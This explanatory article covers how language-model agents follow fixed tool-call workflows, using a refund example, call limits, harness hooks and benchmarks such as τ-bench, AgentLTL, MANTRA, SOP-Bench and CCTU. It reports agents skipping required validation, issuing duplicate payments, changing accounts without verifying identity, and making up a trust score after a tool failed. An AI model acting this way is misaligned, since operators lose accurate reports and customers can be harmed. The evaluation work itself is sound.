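# How language-model agents follow fixed tool-call workflows: call limits, early stopping and checking tool outputs

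## What a fixed tool-call workflow is

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools, read their results and decide what to do next. A tool call is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, that software outside the model executes, for example to look up a customer's order, run a program or send money. An organisation that already has a procedure for a job can write it down for the agent as a workflow that specifies which tools to call, in what order and how often, what to check along the way and what to put in the final report.

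A conventional program would always execute the same steps. An agent is useful when the workflow includes something that programs handle badly, such as a complaint in free text. The drawback is that a model chooses each next step. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's calls, arguments and results. Compliance is the degree to which the trace satisfies the workflow's rules, whether or not the final answer is right.

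### The agent loop

At the start of a run, the harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model receives each tool as text that gives its name, purpose and arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, which holds the standing instructions, in a syntax the model was trained on.

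The model reads all this and produces an output. If the output contains a tool call, that call is only a written request and has no effect until the harness executes it. The harness then adds the result to the context (the text that the model sees) and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeats this cycle until the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user. The model can make hundreds of calls before that message. Anthropic documents the same loop for its Claude models, where the operator can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. If a run reaches either cap, the harness ends it with an error.

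The loop normally ends when the model's output contains no tool call, which doesn't show that the work is complete. If an agent writes that it will run a check but doesn't include the call, the run ends without the check. GitHub's command-line agent separates the two events by emitting one signal whenever the loop ends and another, less reliable one when the model marks the task complete.

A turn is one output of the model, which may contain text, one or more tool calls, or both. Anthropic uses the word in nearly this sense. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply. Under that definition, a limit of one call per turn would rule out almost any workflow.

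### A refund workflow

Suppose that a shop lets an agent handle refunds with four tools.

| Tool | What it does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | returns the items, prices and discounts on an order | at most once |
| `calculate_refund` | computes the amount due | before validation |
| `validate_refund` | checks the amount against the shop's records and returns the approved figure | after calculating and before paying |
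| `issue_refund` | pays the customer | exactly once |

The agent must also make one call per turn, and its final report must state the figure that the validator returned.

A customer wants a refund for a $60 lamp that she bought at a 10 percent discount. In the first turn, the agent calls `lookup_order`, which shows the lamp and the discount. In the second, it calls `calculate_refund`, which returns $54. In the third, it passes that amount to `validate_refund`, which returns $54 as the approved figure. In the fourth, it calls `issue_refund` for $54 and receives a confirmation. In the fifth, it makes no call and tells the customer that it has refunded $54, which ends the loop. Anthropic counts this closing text as a turn, so the run takes five turns for four tools. With a cap of four, the agent would issue the refund, but the run would end in an error before the agent could tell the customer.

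Agents deviate from this workflow in several ways. Some make too many calls, looking up the same order again or putting two calls into one turn. An agent may call `issue_refund`, get a timeout instead of a confirmation, and pay again even though the first payment went through. It may stop after the calculation and perhaps tell the customer that the refund is complete. It may skip the validator and pay right after the calculation. It may report the $60 it calculated itself even though the validator returned $54. It may also claim that the validator approved a figure when it never called the validator.

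### Where a rule can sit

The shop can put a rule such as "issue the refund exactly once" in the prompt, in the tool's description, or in the harness and the tool code it runs.

The prompt can state any rule that language can express, including rules about order and about the final report, but it can't force the agent to follow them. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) measured how much a written policy contributes by testing agents as customer-service staff for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with and without the policy in the prompt. Without it, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the shop fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, so most of its successes seem to have come from using the tools in a common-sense way. For the airline, whose rules are less intuitive, its success rate fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8 to 9.6 percent on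 the airline tasks, apparently because it had made little use of the policy. Both models are long superseded, but with any model, a rule stated in the prompt may not affect what the agent does.

Rules in the prompt can also disappear during a run. When a conversation exceeds the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in, Anthropic's harness replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific early instructions, and advises operators to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

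A tool's description is a good place for rules about that tool, but rules that span several tools are awkward to put there. The description is text in the same context as the prompt, so its wording has no more force than the prompt's. The format of the arguments, however, can be enforced. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes each call match the declared format. A shop could use it to require a validation number in every `issue_refund` call, though strict mode would not check that the number is genuine.

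Only the harness can block a tool call. Anthropic lets operators write hooks, which are functions that run before a tool does and can reject the call. The tool then does not execute, and the model receives the rejection as its result. A hook that counts calls can limit `issue_refund` to one execution whatever the model writes. The model providers enforce some rules themselves. An OpenAI setting restricts each output to zero or one call, and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* describes an equivalent for Claude. In an example from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, a prompt asks GPT-4.1 mini to call a tool twice with the OpenAI setting on, and the model returns one call. Aalto University's *Multi-Step Workflows and Bounded Autonomy*, a course text, lists a limit on tool calls among the common guardrails and attributes the gain in safety to the surrounding application, which limits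 where a bad decision can do damage.

Preventing a forbidden call is easier than ensuring that an agent makes a required one. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking traces against formal rules, separates rules that software can test before a call executes from those it can judge only at the end of the run. For example, the harness can test "validate before paying" by checking for an earlier validation when the agent requests a payment. It can't judge whether the agent has broken "issue the refund at some point" until the run ends, because the agent might still issue the refund. Some interfaces, including OpenAI's, let an operator force a particular call at a particular turn, but Anthropic's newest models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, do not support this.

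One τ-bench task shows that code can enforce part of a rule and leave another part unchecked. The rule allows one call to the shop's exchange tool per order and requires the agent to collect all the items to be exchanged before making it. Yao and colleagues put the one-call limit in the policy, the tool description and the code, which accepts only orders with the status "delivered", a status that the first exchange changes. A customer asked to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The GPT-4o agent exchanged one item first and then could not exchange the other. The code enforced the one-call limit but did not check that the agent had collected both items before calling.

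OpenAI's guide suggests taking such decisions away from the model where possible, by merging functions that always run in sequence and letting code fill in arguments it already has. In the shop, `issue_refund` could run the validation itself, so the agent couldn't skip it.

### Outcome and procedure

In a second run with the same customer and lamp, the agent looks up the order, calculates a refund of $54, pays it and reports that amount. The customer receives the right amount, and the shop's accounts end up exactly as they did after the compliant run. But the agent broke two rules, because it never called `validate_refund` and it took the figure in its report from the calculator. This run would therefore fail if scored on procedure, even though the two runs would score the same on outcome.

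On another order, the calculator misses the discount and returns $60. The validator would catch the error, but an agent that skips it would pay too much.

Elkoussy and Perez draw the same contrast with an agent that answers questions about a code base. In one run it searches the files, opens one and answers from what it found, while in the other it gives the same answer without retrieving anything. They argue that skipping retrieval fails silently once the files no longer match what the model learned in training.

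Skipping a required tool call can have benefits. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) discusses agents that do simple arithmetic themselves when their instructions require a calculator tool. If the answer is right, the agent has saved time and money, and the violation can seem like a feature. The paper attributes the problem to prompts that don't separate binding rules from advice. The case against skipping the refund validator is clearer, because the validator exists to catch orders where the calculation is wrong, and the agent can't tell which those are without calling it.

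### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on compliance comes from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, both from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The agent has a written policy, tools that read and change a database, and at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that only one final database state is correct under the policy.

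The reward for a run is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. The reward does not depend on how the agent reached that result. Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that all of k independent runs of the same task succeed. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models they tested, succeeded on about 61 percent of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 on those tasks was under 25 percent.

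*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone, for example, so it has to talk the customer through it. GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the domain's 114 tasks, which are scored only on conditions in the final state, such as the phone having service. Barres and colleagues also rewrote the telecom policy as a step-by-step workflow. This helped GPT-4.1 and o4-mini slightly in the standard setting but hurt both when they already had the correct sequence of calls, possibly because the two sets of directions confused them.

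Some failures on these benchmarks come from errors by the simulated customer or in the benchmark itself. Human annotators found mistakes by the simulated customer in 40 percent of retail conversations, 47 percent of airline conversations and 16 percent of telecom conversations. These mistakes made the task impossible in 12, 13 and 6 percent of conversations, respectively. Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in all three domains when it released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

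A run can also succeed without following the required procedure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without asking the customer to confirm, against the policy, and still earn the full reward. Sharma and colleagues had a language model extract the rules from the τ²-bench prompts and check traces against them. They found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect reward.

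That 83 percent overstates how often agents took dangerous shortcuts. Sharma and colleagues counted 723 instances across all 140 Claude runs, and 449 of them were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. The policy forbids this, but it rarely harms anyone. In their worked example, an agent correctly cancels two duplicate flights and loses marks for not reading the reservations again afterwards. The airline policy that Yao and colleagues printed doesn't require this second reading; the requirement came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. Other instances were more serious. In seven of them, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity.

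## How compliance with a workflow is scored

An outcome score such as τ-bench's is the same for the shop's compliant refund and the run that skipped the validator, so scoring compliance requires checking the trace itself. Some benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but its verdict can change when it judges the same trace again. A program gives the same verdict every time, but someone must first make the rules exact. "Validate before paying", for example, doesn't specify whether one validation covers two payments, or whether the rule applies to a customer who is owed nothing.

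### From a written rule to a check

Elkoussy and Perez published AgentLTL, a language for writing such rules, in July 2026. It numbers the calls in a trace, and its basic checks, called predicates, are yes-or-no tests on the numbered list. Five predicates cover most of the refund workflow.

| Rule in words | Check | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the refund | `Called(validate_refund)` | the tool appears in the trace |
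| Look up the order at most once | `CalledN(lookup_order, 1, ≤)` | the trace has no more than one such call |
| Validate before paying | `Before(validate_refund, issue_refund)` | both calls occur, and the first validation precedes the first payment |
| Look up the order the customer named | `CalledWith(lookup_order, order number)` | at least one call has that argument |
| Follow the four steps in order | `InOrder(lookup, calculate, validate, issue)` | the calls occur in that order, with or without others in between |

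These definitions settle the open questions, though not always as the shop would want. `Before` compares only the first occurrence of each call, so an agent that validates, pays and then pays again without a second validation still passes. (A variant compares numbered occurrences, such as the second validation with the second payment.) `Before` also fails when either call is missing, so an agent that correctly turns down a customer who is owed nothing would break the rule. `CalledWith` needs only one matching call, so an agent can pass even if it also looks up somebody else's order.

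For rules that don't fit the predicates, AgentLTL has the operators of linear temporal logic, a logic from the 1970s for describing how a system should behave over time. "Globally" means at every point from now on, "finally" means at some point from now on, and "next" means at the following call. "A until B" means that A holds up to the moment B occurs, and that B does occur. "Weak until" doesn't require B to occur, as long as A holds to the end. "B releases A" means that A must hold up to and including the moment B occurs, or to the end if B never does. The shop could use weak until to forbid any payment before a validation. An agent that never pays would satisfy this rule, which is probably what the shop intended.

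Rules can also begin with "for every". To test "the agent calculated a refund for every returned item", the program collects the items from the trace and tests each one. If it finds none, the rule passes. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it distorts one of the experiments described below.

The trace numbers calls rather than turns, so it is not enough to check the shop's limit of one call per turn. AgentLTL accepts custom functions for such cases, and its log records the step at which the agent made each call.

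### Weights and the score

Elkoussy and Perez turn the verdicts into a single number by sorting the checks into six layers and weighting each check by its layer.

| Layer | What its checks cover | Weight of each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | taking the prescribed branch and not the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| 2 | arguments that appear in the prompt | 1.5 |
| 3 | the full sequence of calls | 4.0 |
| 4 | the order of pairs of calls | 3.0 |
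| 5 | the number of calls to a tool | 3.0 |
| 6 | exact arguments, including values computed along the way | 1.0 |

The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated checks) / (weight of all checks),

so a run that breaks nothing scores 1 and a run that breaks everything scores 0.

In AgentLTL's benchmark, software generates the checks from a reference trace, a recording of the correct run. Suppose the shop generates checks the same way from its compliant refund, in which the agent makes each of the four calls once. The software would produce one check on the full sequence (weight 4), one on validating before issuing (3), four on call counts (3 each) and one on looking up the order number given in the customer's message (1.5), for a total weight of 20.5.

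| Run | Violated checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | none | 1.00 |
| Looks up the order twice | one count (3) | 0.85 |
| Pays the refund twice | one count (3) | 0.85 |
| Validates only after paying | sequence, pair order (7) | 0.66 |
| Skips the validator | sequence, pair order, one count (10) | 0.51 |
| Stops after the calculation | sequence, pair order, two counts (13) | 0.37 |

Skipping the validator lowers the score by almost half because a single missing call makes three checks fail. A duplicate call to any tool makes only one check fail, so the run with a harmless second lookup scores 0.85, the same as the run with a second payment that costs the shop $54. The shop couldn't tell from an average score of 0.85 whether its agents were repeating lookups or payments.

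Paying the wrong amount would lower the score even less. If the shop adds a layer 6 check on the amount, the total rises to 21.5, and an agent that does everything else correctly but pays $60 instead of $54 scores 0.95. Elkoussy and Perez give this layer a low weight because, in their tasks, an early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong too, and equal weights would bring the score close to zero for an agent that had followed the procedure. They chose the weights to separate kinds of failure, and they note that the weights don't follow from the formula. A shop that cares about money would set its own weights, or fail any run with the wrong number of `issue_refund` calls, whatever else the agent got right.

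Small differences in how a check is written matter as much as the weights. AgentLTL's specification requires the exact number of calls, but in the one sample result that Elkoussy and Perez print, the count checks pass with at least three calls. If the shop's check also set only a minimum, the double payment would score 1.00.

### Rules that can fail before the run ends

A harness can run only some of the same checks while the agent is still working. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if an unfinished trace can violate it in a way that no later steps could fix. Such a trace is called a bad prefix.

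"Look up the order at most once" is a safety property, a rule that can be broken in a way no later call can undo. Any trace with two lookups breaks it and is called a bad prefix, so the harness can reject the second lookup as soon as the agent requests it. "The agent must eventually validate" is a liveness property. It has no bad prefix, because the agent could always validate on its next call.

Many workflow rules combine two kinds of requirement. "Issue the refund exactly once" means "at most once", which the harness can enforce during the run, and "at least once", which it can judge only at the end. A deadline makes a liveness rule enforceable during the run. If the shop requires a validation within two calls of the calculation, the rule has failed once two other calls have followed the calculation.

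A check can be false partway through a run without having been violated. After the first lookup in the refund workflow, `Before(validate_refund, issue_refund)` is false because neither call has happened, but the agent has done nothing wrong. The harness has to detect a violation that later calls can't undo, which in this case is a request to call `issue_refund` with no `validate_refund` in the trace. Elkoussy and Perez also tested blocking such requests and using compliance as a training reward.

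### Order and correct answers

Before testing any enforcement, Elkoussy and Perez measured how well seven open-weight models followed workflows unaided. They wrote twelve templates, each a procedure with loops, branches or lists, and set each at five difficulty levels. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. In one template, the agent calls a tool, compares the result with a threshold, calls one of two other tools depending on the comparison, and repeats this up to nine times. The tools perform fixed integer arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so a model cannot guess a result from general knowledge. Each model made 360 runs.

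| Model | Full sequence | Pair order | Call counts | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.983 | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.433 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.932 | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.292 | 0.489 | 0.943 | 0.789 | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.735 | 0.944 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.872 | 0.617 | 0.325 |
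| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.864 | 0.596 | 0.556 |

Every model scored lowest on the full-sequence layer, partly because one misplaced or missing call among fifty fails this check. But the pair checks, which cover two calls at a time, also failed often and account for 55 to 77 percent of the weight the models lost. Most models passed more than 90 percent of the checks on branches and on arguments from the prompt. They mostly chose the right tools and called them about the right number of times, but in a different order from the reference.

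Some failures in call order may not matter. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the failures to agents that batch calls into one turn when the procedure has them one after another. In some templates, this can't affect the result. Suppose an agent is given the list 8, 3, 2 and must call `tool_b` on even numbers and `tool_c` on odd ones, then add up the results. The reference trace follows the list and calls b, c, b. An agent that handles both even numbers first would call b, b, c, which fails the sequence check but gives the same sum. That agent has broken the workflow only if the written procedure requires the order of the list, but it fails a check against a single reference trace either way.

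This may explain much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result. The model answered correctly in 94 percent of runs, although its compliance was only 0.735 and it matched the full sequence in 15 percent of runs. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance of 0.874 but answered correctly in 43 percent of runs. An agent can make every call as prescribed and still fail at the work the workflow leaves to the model. On one template, Gemma-4-26B reached a compliance of 96.5 percent but answered correctly in 6.7 percent of runs. No tool in that template adds up the final total, so the agent probably made the right calls and then got the sum wrong.

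Compliance and correctness had a correlation of 0.60 across the 84 combinations of model and template. Neither measure can replace the other, and the models rank differently on each. Qwen3-Next-80B is second on compliance but sixth on correct answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro is fifth on compliance and second on correct answers.

### Whether the answer comes from the tools

The checks so far concern calls, but the shop also requires the final report to state the figure the validator returned. For such rules, AgentLTL has a grounding check, which passes if every file path, identifier or number in the answer appeared in a tool call's result.

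Elkoussy and Perez tested agents on questions about 16 open-source Python projects. They wrote ten questions for each project, all asking which file defines a certain function or class. The agents could list directories and read files. Three models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B, answered the questions under two prompts, which gave 1,917 usable traces. The default prompt told the agent to read the source code and not to rely on memory. The strict prompt told it to use only facts from files it had opened in that session, and to say it didn't know when it found no answer in them.

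Under either prompt, no more than 4.1 percent of any model's answers were both correct and grounded. Under the default prompt, about half of the answers from the two larger models were correct but ungrounded. The smallest model had more grounded answers, but nearly all of them were wrong. For example, it might open a file, fail to find the function there and name the file anyway. That answer counts as grounded because the file's path appeared in a tool result.

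One run shows the failure the check was designed to catch. Qwen3.5-9B had to find a function called `print_progress` in the plotting library matplotlib. It listed three directories, opened no files and gave the library's main initialisation file as the location, which was plausible but wrong. The function was in a helper script in a directory the agent never looked at.

An answer can also be ungrounded without being a guess of this kind. The check counts only what the agent saw in files it opened, so a path that it read in a directory listing is ungrounded even if it is correct. One unsupported name also fails the whole answer, including an answer that is otherwise correct. In another run, Qwen3.5-397B gave a long, wrong answer with 76 checkable names, of which 53 had appeared in files it had read.

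Under the strict prompt, grounding rose for all three models, but mostly because they refused to answer. "I don't know" contains no names to check, so it counts as grounded. Refusals made up 91.7 percent of grounded traces for Qwen3.5-397B, 71.4 percent for Gemma-4-31B and 16 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The measure also barely reflected a real improvement. With the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-397B read about seven more files per run and its share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points, but its share of answers that were both correct and grounded rose only from 0 to 0.3 percent. A usable score would have to count refusals separately.

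Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the ungrounded answers came from memory, because the models had seen popular projects often in training. Their evidence is weak. The main text says that correctness under the default prompt fell from 52 to 24 percent as projects became less popular. The detailed results in the appendix show the reverse, with 52 percent for the least popular projects and 24 percent for the most popular. They explain there that the famous libraries are larger, which makes a function harder to find. If the appendix is right, recall from memory can't be the main reason for correct answers. The study also can't separate the effect of popularity from the effect of size.

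The grounding check would need to specify which tool the figure must come from before the shop could use it. On the order where the calculator misses the discount, an agent that reports the calculator's $60 instead of the validator's $54 would pass the current check, because $60 appears in a tool's result.

### Checks drawn from a manual

AgentLTL's benchmark gets its checks from procedures that software can execute. Real organisations usually have a manual instead, and experts need a long time to turn one into checks by hand. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work, using a language model to write the checks and a logic solver to look for mistakes in them.

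Their software divides the manual into passages, links those that refer to each other and selects a small group of related passages. GPT-5.4 uses these to write a specific scenario, such as a request for one in-stock monitor, and a list of checks for it. Each check requires a call, forbids a call or requires two calls to happen in a particular order. In a separate step, GPT-5.4 writes a "world model" of the same passages, which lists what must be true before the agent may call each tool and what changes after the call.

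The solver, Z3, then searches for traces of up to 16 calls for which the checks and the world model give different results. If a trace passes all the checks but breaks the world model, the checks may be too weak. If the world model allows a trace that fails exactly one check, that check may be too strict. In the monitor scenario, the first version required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker. Z3 returned a trace in which the agent did both in the wrong order, so the software added a rule for the order. After five rounds of repairs, Anand and colleagues discarded the scenarios that still had conflicts and removed some more by hand, leaving 285 of 703 scenarios, in six domains. Three of the domains come from τ²-bench. The longest manual, on aircraft cabin safety, has 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools.

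MANTRA's language avoids the ambiguity in AgentLTL's `Before` by having two forms of order rule. One applies only if the later call occurs, as in "if you pay, validate first". The other requires both calls to occur, as in "validate, then pay". MANTRA also doesn't weight its checks. A run must satisfy every check to pass, so a forbidden double lookup fails the run just as a forbidden double payment does.

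Anand and colleagues ran six smaller models five times on each task, and none came close to full compliance. On the telecom tasks, for example, GPT-5.4-mini passed 57 percent of single attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 50 percent. Each passed all five attempts on 45 percent of the tasks.

The failures look quite different from those in AgentLTL's benchmark. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 58 percent required a call that the agent never made with the right arguments. Another 18 percent were order rules in which the call used as the reference point never happened, and 20 percent failed because the agent made a forbidden call. The agent made the right calls in the wrong order in only 2 percent.

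Part of the contrast between AgentLTL and MANTRA comes from how they classify failures. When an agent skips the shop's validator, AgentLTL records two order failures and one count failure, while MANTRA classifies the same omission as a missing call. The tasks also differ, since AgentLTL's prompts spell out the procedure step by step, whereas an agent in MANTRA has to work out which parts of a long manual apply to the request. Together, the results are consistent with agents following explicit steps loosely and overlooking requirements they have to find themselves, but they don't support a general claim that agents are bad at keeping calls in order.

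Z3 detects only disagreements, and GPT-5.4 wrote both sides, so the cross-check would miss a misreading common to both. Anand and colleagues inspected every scenario that the software had validated and found no such case, but they did find other faults. Some checks allowed only one call to a laboratory test, although the manual sets no limit on it. Others required an exact string, so an agent would fail for writing "United Kingdom" instead of "UK", or an airport code instead of the city's name. In one domain, a medical game, a check accepted only cookies for a diabetic patient. The software had written that check without including another passage of the manual, which lists several suitable foods.

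They fixed or removed the faults they found, but one of the example cases they print still seems to contain an error. A user asks for eye drops for a patient, and an inspection finds a faint glow. The manual passage printed beside the case prescribes anti-radiation medication for this, but the checks require the agent to give `bed_rest`, so an agent that followed the passage would fail.

Some rules can't be written as checks on tool calls. For example, the cabin manual says that crew should not tell passengers about a bomb threat. Forbidding all announcements would be too broad, and forbidding one particular sentence would miss almost every violation. A person or a model has to read the announcement to decide whether it reveals the threat.

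### Scoring the result of a procedure

Most benchmarks avoid these difficulties by scoring the result. The largest example for industrial work is Amazon's *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025). It tested agents on more than 1,800 tasks from ten standard operating procedures, the written instructions companies use for routine work such as classifying dangerous goods or registering patients. The agent receives the procedure, a task and a set of tools, and must return a final decision.

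Compliance with a workflow can be scored with three rates. The completion rate is the share of tasks that the agent marks as complete. The conditional success rate is the share of those completed tasks with the expected output. The task success rate is the share of all tasks with the expected output, which equals the product of the other two rates. On tasks involving dangerous goods, one agent completed 68 percent of the tasks and was right on 87 percent of those, for a task success rate of 59 percent.

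The first two rates separate agents that fail to finish from agents that finish with the wrong result. In the aircraft inspection procedure, an agent that used the model's built-in tool calling marked every task as complete but was right on only 1 percent. A second agent used the same model with ReAct, a design in which the model writes out its reasoning between calls. It completed 97 percent of the tasks and succeeded on 87 percent. Overall, the first agent succeeded on 27 percent of tasks and the ReAct agent on 48 percent. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which has long been superseded. The current version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to 2,411 tasks in twelve domains. With ReAct, Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 72.4 percent and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63.3 percent.

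None of the three rates measures whether the agent followed the procedure. In the video classification procedure, a task needs five of the 25 available tools, and the rest include distractors that resemble the right ones. The tool-calling agent used at least one wrong tool in every run, yet Nandi and colleagues scored 52 percent of its tasks as successes. A check that forbade unneeded tools would have failed every task.

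An outcome score also can't explain a failure. On a procedure for moderating flagged content, the tool-calling agent failed every task, and the reasons could be found only in the logs. The agent had called all four required tools in about two thirds of the tasks, but 79 percent of its calls failed, often because it passed arguments of the wrong type or called the tools out of sequence. In some runs it skipped steps. When the tool that calculates a user's trust score failed, the agent made up a score between 0 and 100 and carried on.

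Scoring by outcome has an advantage over scoring against a reference trace, because any route to the right decision gets full credit. An agent that handles the items on a list in an unusual order loses nothing. However, a lucky guess also gets full credit. The simpler of two procedures for detecting referral abuse in the current version has only three possible outcomes, so an agent could reach the right one without calling the tools whose results should determine it.

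How well these scores carry over to real work depends on the tasks and tools. The 2025 version of SOP-Bench describes its procedures as synthetic texts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 generated under human supervision. The current version says human experts wrote them and a model then refined them, although the ten original procedures have the same lengths and complexity ratings in both versions. SOP-Bench's tools are mock-ups that return stored answers, which makes runs repeatable. AgentLTL's runs are also repeatable because its arithmetic functions always return the same output for the same input, but Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that using such functions leaves out tools with variable results and partial failures. These benchmarks therefore don't test what an agent does when, for example, `issue_refund` times out after the money has left the account.

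## Limits on the number of tool calls

A call limit caps the number of tool calls an agent may make. A one-call-per-turn limit allows only one call in each model output but any number of turns. A per-tool limit allows at most n calls to a named tool per run. A total budget caps the calls to all tools together, and the agent can use them all on one tool or in one turn. An agent can stay within any one of these limits while breaking the other two.

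Suppose the shop adds a total budget of four calls to its existing limits. The compliant run uses all four, and each run below differs from it in one way.

| What the agent does | One call per turn | One `lookup_order`, one `issue_refund` | Four calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts `lookup_order` and `calculate_refund` into the same turn | broken | kept | kept |
| Sends a malformed `lookup_order`, then a correct one | kept | depends on the count | depends on the count |
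| Requests `issue_refund` too early, and again after the harness blocks it and the validation is done | kept | depends on the count | depends on the count |
| Looks up a second order from the same customer | kept | broken | broken |

When the lookup is malformed or the payment is blocked, the agent requests five calls and the harness executes four, so whether the agent stayed within the limit depends on whether the limit counts requested or executed calls. The shop should count executed calls if it wants to prevent a double payment, because a blocked request moves no money. It may prefer to count requests to control costs, since it pays for the model's output even when a call isn't executed.

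The second order also makes it unclear what "once" refers to. If the shop means once per order, as in τ-bench's exchange rule, the agent has kept to the per-tool limit, but its five calls still exceed the budget.

### Counting rules in practice

Published systems differ on whether failed calls count toward the limit. In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026), an agent may make 60 submissions to a program that predicts protein structures, not counting invalid inputs and failed predictions. In *Cite What You Explore* (2026), where an agent searches a medical knowledge graph, failed attempts and empty results count. If the shop's one permitted lookup ran and failed, another would therefore be allowed under the protein agent's rule but not under the medical agent's. Neither system counts the software's automatic retries as additional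 calls.

Some budgets count calls to the model instead of calls to tools. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares two ways for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to control a robot. In one test with a cap of 40 model calls, an agent that used tool calls pulled a door handle a few centimetres per model call and was still pulling when the calls ran out. Under the same cap, an agent that wrote code pulled the handle along its whole arc in a single step and finished the task.

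How the harness handles an extra call matters as much as the limit itself. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave an agent a simulated door and two keys, either of which it could use. In 12 of 48 sessions, the agent requested inspections of both keys in its first output. The harness allowed one call per output, so it rejected both inspections and ended the session. All 12 sessions failed, and the other 36 succeeded. A harness that returned an error or ran only one of the inspections would have given the agent another chance, but Yin did not test either option. The experiment used one model, served under the name deepseek-flash.

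### CCTU

The most detailed measurements of call limits come from *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark that tested nine models on 200 questions from an existing dataset. An agent must answer each question with tools, with an average of about nine tools per question. A language model produced a correct run for each question and then wrote constraints to fit that run. Graduate students reviewed the results and revised 44 of the tasks and the checking code for 54. There are twelve types of constraint, and an average task has seven of them.

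| Group | Constraint types | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | number of rounds, total tool calls, calls to a specific tool | too many rounds end the task; the harness disregards calls over the total; a tool over its own limit becomes unavailable |
| Behaviour | order of calls, calls that must occur together, number of calls in one turn | the harness rejects the call and explains why, or ignores the surplus calls |
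| Toolset | available tools and parameters, required parameters, parameter types | the call fails |
| Response | length, format and content of the final answer | the agent must write the answer again |

After each round, or turn, software checks the trace so far and reports any violation to the agent, so CCTU also measures whether agents correct themselves.

In one task, the agent has to work out whether a monument is older than the telephone. It must identify the monument from a chain of clues that begins with a philosopher famous for an allegory. It has 13 tools and 20 rounds. It may use the tool that identifies philosophers at most once, and must do so before looking up any historical figure. Its answer must end with a full stop.

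The code for this per-tool limit counts every call the model writes by the tool's name alone, including malformed calls and calls with new arguments. The same prompt tells the agent to keep retrying when a tool fails. If the one permitted call fails, the agent can't follow both instructions unless another tool can supply the same fact. The reviewers found a related problem in a question about the combined wattage of two cooking appliances. The generated limit allowed one tool call, but the agent needed one for each appliance, so the reviewers raised the limit.

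CCTU has two scores. The solve rate is the share of tasks in which the agent answers every part of the question and meets every constraint, even if it first broke some and then corrected them. The perfect solve rate counts only tasks with no violations. If an agent requests one lookup too many, learns from the feedback that it has passed the limit and finishes without requesting another, the task can still count toward the solve rate, but not the perfect solve rate.

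Each model answered all the questions three times in each of two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out extended reasoning before it acts. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Model | Solve rate, thinking | Perfect solve rate, thinking | Solve rate, non-thinking | Perfect solve rate, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.8 | 16.5 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
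| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2 | 14.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.3 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.8 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.3 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 10.7 |

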